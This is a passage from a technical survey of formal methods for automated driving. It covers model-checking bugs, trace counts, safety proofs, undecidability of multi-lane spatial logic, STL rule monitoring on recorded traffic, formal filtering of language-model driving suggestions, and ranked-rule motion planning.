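The printed pseudocode can return a wrong answer because it stores each result under the time step and the part of the formula, but not under the viewpoint. For example, □ @ego ◇ B means that B occupies every cell the ego vehicle visits, either at the same time or later. Suppose the ego vehicle moves from row 2 to row 3 while B moves from row 1 to row 2. B never reaches row 3, so the formula is false. At step 0, the checker evaluates ◇ B from row 2, finds B there at step 1, and stores "true" for "◇ B at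 step 1". At step 1, it should evaluate ◇ B from row 3, but it reuses the stored result and returns "true".

Other passages in the paper describe storing the viewpoint as well. This avoids the error, but the table of results can then become larger than the size assumed in the paper's bound on running time. The tests for following, crossing, overtaking and platooning would give correct results either way, because none of them checks more than one step ahead after an "at".

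### Running times

Tulcan and colleagues ran the tests on a workstation with an i7-14700 processor and 32 GB of memory, and set a limit of ten minutes per run. The table gives the time in seconds for one moderately sized case per manoeuvre, followed by the largest case tested.

| Manoeuvre | Moderate case | Baseline | Optimized | Motion | Largest case | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 9 rows, 3 states | 14.7 | 11.9 | 0.69 | 18 rows, 3 states | 20.5 |
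| Crossing | 3 by 3 grid, 3 states | 15.9 | 18.4 | 0.12 | 4 by 4 grid, 4 states | 25.0 |
| Overtaking | 4 rows, 3 states | 11.1 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 4 rows, 5 states | 48.2 |
| Platooning | 2 members, 3 states | over 600 | over 600 | 1.75 | 5 members, 3 states | 101 |

For overtaking with four states, the optimized algorithm took 46.8 seconds, but the baseline did not finish. In the crossing test, filtering the states took more time than it saved.

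The motion algorithm makes larger tests possible, but the number of traces still grows exponentially with their length. Each additional state in the overtaking test multiplies its running time by about 13. At that rate, a test with six states would take more than ten minutes.

### One hazard and 17 million traces

The fifth driving test shows how expensive a proposition can be. B is to the right of the ego vehicle, and a hazard h that never moves blocks the road ahead. The ego vehicle must drive on until it can change to the right-hand lane behind B. With ○ for the ordinary "next" and [*Front*] for "in every cell ahead", the formula is

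@ego (Right B ∧ ⟨Front⟩ □h ∧ (*advance* until *move right*))

- *advance*: @ego ↓v ○ @ego (Back v ∧ □¬h)
- *move right*: @ego ↓v ○ @ego (Left v ∧ ⟨Front⟩ B ∧ [Front] □¬h)

The test uses a 2 by 2 grid. Two vehicles have 16 possible arrangements on it, and the hazard h can be true in any of 16 sets of cells, which makes 256 states. The number of traces of up to three states is 256 + 65,536 + 16,777,216 = 16,843,008. Without the hazard there would be 4,368. All three algorithms generate the full 16.8 million, because the test has no assumptions that would rule any out. Traces of four states would add another 4.3 billion. Generating these would take more than four and a half hours at the fastest rate measured for up to three states, which was about 65 seconds for all 16.8 million traces.

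The formula also allows hazards to appear and disappear in the cells it does not mention. On this grid, 32 two-state traces therefore satisfy it, although the vehicles move the same way in all of them. The ego vehicle starts in the rear left cell and moves right at once, while B advances. In half of these traces, the ego vehicle moves onto a hazard. In the test code, "ahead" starts with the next cell, and *move right* sets no condition on the cell that the ego vehicle enters. The condition "and □¬h" has to be added to *move right*, as in *advance*.

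Adding a third state makes the problem worse because the formula no longer restricts either vehicle once the ego vehicle has changed lane. Both can then jump to any cell, including the same one, so 2,048 three-state traces count as avoiding the hazard.

Tulcan and colleagues present the test as a reason to use named vehicles and motion assumptions. If the hazard is a broken-down lorry, an engineer can name it and declare it static. The lorry then occupies one of four possible cells and stays there throughout the trace, so the number of traces falls to 4 × 4,368 = 17,472. A hazard that covers several cells would need several names.

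### Finding a safe trace and ruling out an unsafe one

The code for each test has one list of "assumptions" and another of "conclusions", but according to its documentation these names are only a convention. The checker joins all the formulas with "and", so it returns only safe traces, whereas a proof would have to show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

A proof of safety requires the opposite search, for traces that satisfy the assumptions but break the conclusion. For following, the conclusion "always, at ego, not B" becomes "eventually, at ego, B". On a lane of three rows, with traces of up to three states, the searches give these results:

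| Search | Traces found |
|---|---|
| "Safe follow" and no collision | 9 |
| "Safe follow" and a collision | 7 |
| "Safe follow", different starting cells and a collision | 0 |

The seven unsafe traces all begin with both vehicles in row 1, which "safe follow" does not rule out. In one, B stays in row 1 while the ego vehicle drives to row 2 and then row 3, so the vehicle that should be following is ahead. The checker's usual search never reveals this problem, because the conclusion removes these traces from the results.

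The empty result in the last row proves that, on this lane, vehicles that start in different cells cannot collide within three states. An empty result could also mean that the assumptions contradict each other, so it is worth searching for safe traces too. Here that search finds nine, which confirms that the assumptions can hold.

The limits on size can also make a search miss a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle advances two cells per step, while B starts four cells ahead and advances one. They collide after four steps, in row 9 if the ego vehicle started in row 1. A search limited to eight rows or four states would miss the collision.

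A search on a fixed grid can do without a limit on trace length. Two vehicles on three rows have only nine joint positions. If their next moves depend only on where they are now, the shortest route to a collision never repeats a joint position, so checking traces of up to nine states is enough to find or rule out a collision at any length. Many model checkers use this fact by recording the states they have already visited. This is harder with HSTL, because the binder lets a formula refer to a cell that a vehicle left many steps earlier.

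Removing the limit on the number of rows requires an argument instead of a search. The argument for "safe follow" is short. At each step, the ego vehicle either enters a cell that B is not in or stays where it is with B in the next cell. Either way, the ego vehicle and B end the step in different cells, whatever the length of the road.

### What happens between two states

A trace records where the vehicles are at each step but not how they got there. In each example below, "always, at ego, not B" is true even though the vehicles would have collided. Cells are written as (row, column), with column 1 on the left.

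| | Ego vehicle | B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping cells head-on | (1,1) to (2,1) | (2,1) to (1,1) |
| Skipping a cell | (1,1) to (3,1) | stays at (2,1) |
| Crossing diagonally | (1,2) to (2,1) | (1,1) to (2,2) |

Whether vehicles can swap places or skip over each other depends on the motion assumptions. In "safe follow", no vehicle reverses or advances by more than one cell at a time, so neither can happen. In the overtaking test, the ego vehicle can advance two cells at a time in the left lane. B never enters that lane, but the ego vehicle could jump over a broken-down car if one were there.

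For vehicles that stay in one lane, one extra clause catches both swapping and skipping:

□ ¬(@ego ⟨Front⟩ B ∧ ○ @ego ⟨Back⟩ B)

B is therefore never ahead of the ego vehicle in one state and behind it in the next. The diagonal crossing needs a similar clause with *Left* and *Right*.

Shorter time steps also help, but they greatly increase the number of possible traces. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same drive. Two unrestricted vehicles on the 3 by 3 grid then have 282 billion traces of six states, instead of half a million traces of three states.

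A cell model leaves out the exact distance between cars. If each cell is 30 m long and each car is 5 m long, two cars in neighbouring cells can be anywhere from touching to 50 m apart. A proof about cells therefore establishes little about the gaps between cars until the cells are related to physical distances. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski make such a connection for MLSL, so that the safety of lane changes in the spatial model carries over to a model of the vehicles' motion.

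Positions can be hard to model even in a model checker that treats time as continuous. Schwammberger considered adding an existing distance controller to the UPPAAL model of lane changes. That controller was designed for one lane and two cars, and divides space into discrete units. On several lanes, any neighbouring car might move in front of the ego vehicle, so the model would have to track all of them and would quickly become too large. All the cars in the published check therefore drive at the same constant speed. UPPAAL also does not accept MLSL, so Schwammberger had to translate the spatial formulas by hand, and the result depends on that translation being correct.

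### What no program can decide

MLSL uses continuous positions, so a checker cannot list every state. Linker and Hilscher proved that satisfiability is undecidable for MLSL with length measurement, which means that no program can determine, for every formula, whether some traffic situation satisfies it. Such a program could have detected conditions that can never be true or shown that two versions of a rule are equivalent.

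Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers with a finite number of internal states and two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, or subtracts one unless the counter is zero, and then selects the next state. No program can determine for every such machine whether it will halt.

For each machine, Linker and Hilscher construct a formula that some traffic snapshot satisfies exactly when the machine halts. The snapshot contains the machine's entire run, laid out along the road. Each step of the run takes up five stretches of equal length k:

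| Stretch | What is on the road |
|---|---|
| 1 | A marker made of a claim, a reservation and another claim |
| 2 | One reservation for each unit in the first counter |
| 3 | A claim as a separator |
| 4 | One reservation for each unit in the second counter |
| 5 | Another claim as a separator |

The lane containing this pattern represents the machine's internal state. Other parts of the formula compare each point with the point 5k further along the road. They copy the reservations from one step to the next and add or remove one as the instruction requires. The last part requires the pattern to reach the lane for the machine's final state.

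Nothing moves in this snapshot, so the undecidability comes from the spatial formulas alone. The problem remains undecidable on a one-lane road, because different markers can represent the internal states. It also remains undecidable without length measurement.

However, the construction requires an unlimited supply of cars whose reservations can shrink without limit. Real traffic could never meet these conditions. If k is 10 m and a counter reaches 1,000, each reservation is about 5 mm long.

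Satisfiability becomes decidable if the numbers of cars and lanes are fixed. "Some car" then becomes a finite list of alternatives, and each point where a formula divides the road becomes an unknown real number. This turns the formula into a statement in the theory of real-closed fields, which uses only arithmetic, comparison, logical connectives and quantifiers over real numbers. Algorithms can decide every such statement, although large ones can take far too long in practice.

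Ody (2017), in *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information*, uses the same theory with a different restriction. The procedure takes one finite sequence of MLSL transitions and decides whether a spatial formula holds at every point in time, including between transitions. This avoids the sampling errors of a grid, but the answer applies only to that sequence. Ody (2020) develops this work in a doctoral thesis of the same title, with special attention to imprecise sensor readings.

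Undecidability also means that no correct set of proof rules can derive every MLSL formula that is true in all situations. If one could, a program could decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible. The program would run the machine and, at the same time, search for a proof that the machine's formula can never be satisfied, and one of the two would eventually succeed.

Linker and Hilscher's proof system is sound, meaning that everything it derives is true, and it is strong enough to prove their lemma about lane changes. It has no rules for working out whether a transition, such as making a reservation, is possible, so the user has to assume this where necessary. In Linker's later Isabelle version, a proof about traffic can also use Isabelle's general rules of reasoning.

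### Proofs with letters in place of numbers

A theorem prover can handle continuous motion and unspecified parameters because it works with equations instead of lists of positions. Suppose a car at position x with speed v brakes at a constant rate b. Its stopping point is

s = x + v²/(2b)

While the car brakes, x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −b. The stopping point therefore changes at the rate

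v + (2v × (−b))/(2b) = v − v = 0

If the stopping point is short of an obstacle when braking begins, it stays short of it, and the car can never pass its stopping point. This holds at every moment of the stop, for every initial speed and every positive b. The model has no cells or time steps, so the car cannot jump over anything.

The checker for HSTL needs only a grid and a formula, but to write this proof someone had to think of looking at s. Strauss and Mitsch's proof of RSS likewise depends on an invariant about both cars' stopping points. Such invariants are harder to find when a model includes more detail.

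A proof needs an exact definition of everything it covers, and the software that drives a car is too complex to define in full. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) calls this the modelling problem and solves it by leaving that software out of the proof. A simple decision module monitors the situation and hands control to a basic, safe controller when an RSS condition is about to fail. The proof covers only the decision module, the basic controller and the car's motion, so the main software can be a black box.

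They write each result as a statement with five parts:

A : [P] α [Q] : G

If P is true at the start and the assumption A holds throughout, then the program α finishes, Q is true at the end, and the guarantee G holds throughout. When the ego vehicle follows another car, P could be that the gap is larger than d_min, A that the car ahead never brakes harder than b_max, α the RSS response, Q that the ego vehicle has stopped, and G that the cars have not collided.

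The theorem that Eberhart and colleagues prove guarantees G only while the assumption A holds. The claim in their introduction that "controllers backed by logical proofs never go wrong" is therefore broader than what they prove.

Part of their work deals with assumptions that fail during a manoeuvre. In their example, a car must pull over and stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. The main plan guarantees that it gets there without a collision, provided the other vehicles keep their speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car switches to the RSS rule for following, which tolerates changes of speed but does not guarantee reaching the shoulder.

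The proof combines the separate proofs for the two rules, so nobody has to analyse the whole manoeuvre again. However, the fallback requires a sufficient gap to the vehicle ahead when it starts. Another driver can brake at any moment, so the main plan must maintain this gap throughout. A plan that briefly enters a shorter gap could be safe while everyone keeps their speed, but leave the car with no safe fallback when someone brakes.

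## Checking recorded and planned trajectories

A monitor can check recorded or planned trajectories one at a time, whether software or a human produced them. It can be used when driving software is too complex for a proof, as it usually is, and for human drivers, who have no software to verify.

### From positions to a verdict

The interstate monitor of Maierhofer and colleagues first turns positions and speeds into truth values and then evaluates the formula. The table shows both stages for R_G1, the safe-distance rule, with the group's braking values and a one-second time step. The ego vehicle follows a car in its lane, and no other vehicle has cut in. The car ahead slows from 30 to 29 m/s, and the ego vehicle does the same a second later.

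| Time | Front of ego vehicle | Rear of car ahead | Gap | Speeds (ego, ahead) | Safe distance | Keeps safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 14 m | 14 m | 30, 30 m/s | 11.1 m | true |
| 1 s | 30 m | 43.5 m | 13.5 m | 30, 29 m/s | 14.0 m | false |
| 2 s | 59.5 m | 72.5 m | 13 m | 29, 29 m/s | 10.7 m | true |

The rule begins with "always", so a single false value means the whole trajectory violates it. The predicate is false at 1 second because of the difference in speed, and true again at 2 seconds, even though the gap is smallest then. A monitor that sampled only every two seconds would have missed the violation.

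### What the ends of a recording hide

An "always" formula that holds throughout a recording has been checked only for the recorded period. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair* therefore notes in its definition of STL that the signal must be long enough for the operators, and that shorter signals need a separate interpretation. In the interstate rules, an operator without a time limit applies up to the end of the trace.

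The point at which a recording ends can change the result for rule R_I5. Under this rule, the ego vehicle must not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is on an access ramp and will eventually join the main carriageway. Suppose the ego vehicle moves right and forces the joining driver to brake. If the recording stops before that driver reaches the carriageway, the "eventually" condition is false and the ego vehicle counts as compliant.

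A long recording causes the opposite problem because the formula also puts no time limit on the ego vehicle's move to the right. A driver who lets someone join and moves right five minutes later to take an exit therefore breaks the rule.

A recording can also miss relevant events that happened before it started. R_G1 allows three seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in, but the monitor has to observe the cut-in begin. If a car cut in one second before the recording started, the monitor detects a short gap but no cut-in that would permit it.

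### The interstate rules on recorded traffic

Maierhofer's group evaluated more than 2,500 trajectories, each several seconds long. Nearly all the results come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The group left R_I5 out of this test because the recordings contained no access ramps.

| Rule | Requirement | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
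| R_G2 | Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| R_G3 | Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| R_G4 | Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| R_I1 | Do not stop | 100% |
| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| R_I3 | Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| R_I4 | Form an emergency lane in slow traffic | 100% |
| All eight | | 36.56% |

The three scores of 100% are vacuous because, as the group reports, the relevant situations did not occur. R_I4 applies only in congestion or slow-moving traffic, so its condition was never met. R_I1 and R_I3 forbid stopping, reversing and turning, and no driver did any of these. The scores show that the formulas produced no false alarms in free-flowing traffic. However, a faulty formula that always returned "true" would also have scored 100%, so the test provides no evidence that these formulas can detect an offence.

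The last row implies that at most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the individual violation rates add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. Drivers who followed too closely almost never exceeded a speed limit, perhaps because they could go no faster than the car in front.

### Why so many drivers failed

A small group of generally reckless drivers would have produced more overlap than this, so the low scores need another explanation.

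Some of the violations of R_G1 must be dangerous. At a steady 30 m/s, the group's values require a gap of only 11 m, which the ego vehicle covers in less than 0.4 seconds. Few people could brake in time at that distance.

But the same formula flags drivers who are about to overtake. A car at 35 m/s approaching a lorry at 23 m/s needs a gap of about 47 m. If the car changes lane 40 m behind the lorry, it breaks the rule, although its driver never intended to follow. Drivers routinely get this close because they rely on being able to escape into the free lane beside them, and R_G1 does not account for that lane. Reporting the difference in speed at each violation would distinguish these drivers from tailgaters.

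The 63% score depends on the thresholds as well as on how people drove. With the more cautious RSS example values, far fewer drivers would comply.

Violations of R_G3 are more likely due to habit than to a badly chosen threshold, since most speed limits come directly from the law. The test applies a limit of 80 km/h to lorries, but the speed limiters required by EU law allow up to 90 km/h. A lorry driver can therefore break the rule for a whole journey. The published score does not separate lorries from cars.

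Counting by vehicle makes all these scores look worse, because a driver who exceeds the limit for a single 0.04-second step counts the same as one who speeds throughout the recording.

### Tests on other roads

*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) compared the Lyft, nuPlan, Argoverse 2 and DeepUrban driving datasets. The median speeds were 6–7 m/s, the median gaps 18–30 m and the median times to collision 6–7 seconds. At 7 m/s, even the cautious RSS values require only 15 m, so a typical gap in these recordings was long enough. However, the number of drivers who kept too short a gap can't be determined from the medians, and a third of them could have done so.

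In 2024, *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self driving vehicle* presented a monitor that can run during the drive and uses triggers to organise its checks. The researchers tested it on recordings of Chinese drivers and in a real vehicle. Where the law leaves thresholds unclear, they derived values from real driving and analysed how sensitive the results were to the choice of threshold.

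Testers can avoid vacuous results by provoking the situations that a rule governs. For *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, researchers put a monitor in the boot of automated vehicles and tested 20 driving systems in 15 scenarios. The vehicles drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic that reacted to them. The researchers based the scenarios on situations in which human drivers often break the law, and measured the percentage of systems that committed each violation. These percentages are not comparable with the highD scores, because ordinary traffic seldom presents so many difficult situations in a row.

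### Robustness and measurement error

In STL, the robustness of the safe-distance requirement is the actual gap minus the required gap. In the worked example, the values are +2.9 m, −0.5 m and +2.3 m. The "always" operator takes the smallest value, so the robustness of the whole trajectory is −0.5 m, which means the ego vehicle was half a metre too close at its worst moment. If it had started 1 m further back, the robustness would have been about +0.5 m and the trajectory would have complied.

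"And" takes the smallest robustness value, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. The results can be misleading. The robustness of "if *a* then *b*" can be high merely because *a* is far from true. The calculation can also compare values in different units. If a car is 2 m above the safe distance and 0.5 m/s below the speed limit, the robustness of the two requirements together is 0.5, although metres and metres per second are not comparable.

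The gap's margin also does not reflect what the vehicle can still do about a problem. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* instead samples 1,000 possible trajectories of the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds and bases the robustness on them.

Measurement error matters most when the margin is small. Suppose that, at 1 second in the example, the sensor measures the car ahead at 29.2 m/s instead of 29 m/s. The calculated safe distance falls from 14.0 m to 13.4 m. The gap of 13.5 m is now sufficient, so an error of 0.2 m/s changes the verdict for the whole trajectory from "violation" to "compliant".

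Errors more often make a lawful drive look like a violation over a long recording, because an "always" rule fails if it is false at a single step. Suppose a driver keeps just above the safe distance for ten seconds, or 250 steps of 0.04 seconds. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a wrong "false", the check has a 92% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. Real errors usually persist over several steps, which makes this probability lower but still much higher than 1%.

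Maierhofer's group allows for an error of 0.01 m/s when deciding whether a vehicle is standing still or reversing, but the predicates for safe distance and speed limits have no such allowance. One remedy is to add a third verdict, "unclear", for any margin smaller than the possible error. This works less well for predicates such as "in the same lane", which change abruptly. If an error of a few centimetres puts the corner of a neighbouring car over the lane line, that car counts as being ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, perhaps only 3 m away.

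### Switching to a verified response

A monitor that checks the situation while the car is moving can also intervene. The decision module of Eberhart and colleagues does this by handing control to the verified controller. The main planner gets control back when the RSS condition holds again with some margin.

The two switching points need different margins, because a gap that fluctuated around a single threshold could make the car keep switching back and forth. If the required gap is 30 m, for example, the simple controller might take over at 31 m and hand back control at 33 m. Eberhart and colleagues also describe a counter that limits the number of switches and a timer that limits how soon switching can happen and how long it can go on.

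For pulling over onto the hard shoulder, two safe controllers back up the main planner. The first reaches the stopping place if the other vehicles keep their speed. The second applies the RSS rule for following and is the fallback for the first. The proof for all three controllers together covers safety but not whether the manoeuvre ever finishes.

They tested this design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. They varied the stopping place, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when other vehicles braked. There were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place whenever the other vehicles did not brake. They do not report how many simulations they ran.

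Two of the runs show how the ego vehicle recovers from an interruption. It started at 14 m/s and the other three vehicles at 10 m/s, with one of them 30 m ahead. The ego vehicle was accelerating to merge in front of a car in the next lane when the vehicle ahead braked at 3 m/s², so the second controller took over and slowed the ego vehicle down. In one run, the braking phase was short and the ego vehicle then resumed its original plan. In the other, the braking phase lasted longer and the original plan was no longer safe, so the ego vehicle merged behind the other car instead. It reached its stopping place in both runs.

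### Checking what a language model proposes

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use formulas to filter the decisions of a large language model. Their program, SanDRA, describes the traffic situation in words and asks the model for a ranked list of actions. Each action combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, and has a formula:

| Action | Formula in words |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | Always, acceleration is between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s² |
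| Accelerate | Always, acceleration is above 0.2 m/s² |
| Decelerate | Always, acceleration is below −0.2 m/s² |
| Stop | Eventually the car stands still, and remains so |
| Follow the lane | Always, the car is in its current lane |
| Change lane | Eventually the car is in the neighbouring lane, and remains there |

A car is "in a lane" if any part of it overlaps the lane. Taken literally, this definition means that a car straddling the line between two lanes for the whole period satisfies both "follow the lane" and "change lane".

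SanDRA combines the formulas for an action with the traffic rules and uses reachability analysis to compute which states the car could reach at each future step without a collision or a violation. If no such state exists at some step, it rejects the action and tries the next on the list. If every action fails, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre, normally braking.

The computed set contains every state the car can reach, but it may also contain states the car cannot reach. An empty set therefore proves that the action is impossible, but a non-empty set does not prove that a safe trajectory exists. The trajectory planner still has to find one, and the fail-safe manoeuvre has to remain available in case the planner fails.

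In one example, the ego vehicle approached a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the command "drive faster". GPT-4o's three suggestions were, in order, accelerating into the right-hand lane, changing to that lane at constant speed, and slowing down in the current lane. SanDRA rejected the first two because the reachable sets became empty. The third was collision-free but failed once the traffic rules were included. The ego vehicle was already going too fast to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead without braking abruptly, so R_G1 and R_G2 conflicted and it made a fail-safe stop.

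Lin and colleagues then tested 800 urban scenarios from the MONA dataset. On average, at least one of the model's first three suggestions passed the collision check in 99.8% of cases. They left the traffic rules out of this test because many human drivers had broken them in earlier recordings, which made human driving a poor benchmark.

Checking took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small local model took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions without a language model was also faster than waiting for the model's answer. The model is therefore not needed to find a safe action, but it contributes by choosing among the safe ones.

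The last test compared SanDRA in a motorway simulator with DiLu, a language-model driver that has a memory of past situations but no formal check. The table gives the results of 30 runs on a four-lane road with dense traffic. "Most likely" means that SanDRA predicted one trajectory for each other vehicle, and "all" means that it allowed for every movement within set limits.

| Driver | Predicted movements | Traffic rules checked | Runs without collision | Lawful, collision-free steps (of 30) | Distance travelled |
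|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | – | no | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA | most likely | no | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA | most likely | yes | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA | all | no | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m |
| SanDRA | all | yes | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m |

SanDRA had to allow for all movements to prevent collisions in every run. In lighter traffic, when it allowed for only the most likely movements and applied no traffic rules, 83.3% of its runs were free of collisions, compared with 93.3% for DiLu.

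Even the best version broke a rule in about nine of 30 steps. Most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so no action could have made the first steps lawful. The ego vehicle often had to brake to restore the distance, which is why the versions that checked the rules didn't travel as far.

### When every trajectory breaks a rule

Althoff and colleagues write that a vehicle can fully control whether it follows the rules unless other road users break them. This is true only if the rules never conflict. A broken-down car in the lane creates a conflict, because the ego vehicle can pass it only by violating the rule "always stay in lane".

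Engineers handle such conflicts by ranking the rules. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which keeping clear of pedestrians ranks above staying in lane. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules in a hierarchy, and a stricter version by Xiao and colleagues in which every rule can be compared with every other. In the less strict version, a planner may have no basis for choosing between two trajectories that break different rules, because those rules may not be ranked against each other.

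Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank all rules in a single order. They compare trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first and use the next rule only to break a tie.

This comparison is too sensitive when it uses exact numbers. A trajectory with violations of 3.005 and 100 would rank above one with 3.006 and 2, because its violation of the first rule is 0.001 smaller. The group therefore sorts violations into levels, with 0 for no violation. The table shows five ways to deal with the broken-down car, with avoiding a collision ranked above making progress, and making progress above staying in lane.

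| Trajectory | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c: passes and stays out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e: stays in lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d: stays in lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane. The worst level for leaving the lane is 3, so it can never outweigh one level of lack of progress, which adds 4. The two lower rules together add at most 27, less than the 32 for a collision. The planner can therefore minimise a single number and still follow the ranking. If it added the levels without weights, trajectories d and e would both score 5, and a collision would count as no worse than waiting.

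Comparing levels can also reverse the order given by an exact comparison. Trajectory c makes slightly more progress than a, so an exact comparison would rank c higher. But both have the same level of progress, so the lane rule applies and ranks a higher.

Ordinary robustness is the same for a and b, because both cross the lane line by the same maximum distance. Halder's group therefore adds the duration of a violation to its size. In their traffic tests, each further time step of 0.2 seconds outside the lane counts as much as an extra metre. A car 1 m over the line has a violation of 4 if it stays outside the lane for three further steps, and 13 if it stays there for twelve.

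In tests with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the method took 0.38 seconds on average to plan the next three seconds. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it did find one, the quality was nearly the same as the new method's. But the new method is too slow for a car that makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, as in the paper's simulation of a busy junction. It also searches by sampling, so it may miss the best trajectory.

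The result depends heavily on the ranking. In the list of 12 rules, staying in lane is sixth, keeping traffic moving is tenth, and keeping to the schedule is twelfth. If staying in lane also ranked above progress in the example, trajectory e would be the best option and the car would wait behind the broken-down vehicle.

Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated system approve each deliberate violation, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused. A person could hardly review a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so an automated system would have to make most of these decisions. It would need its own specification of which violations are acceptable.
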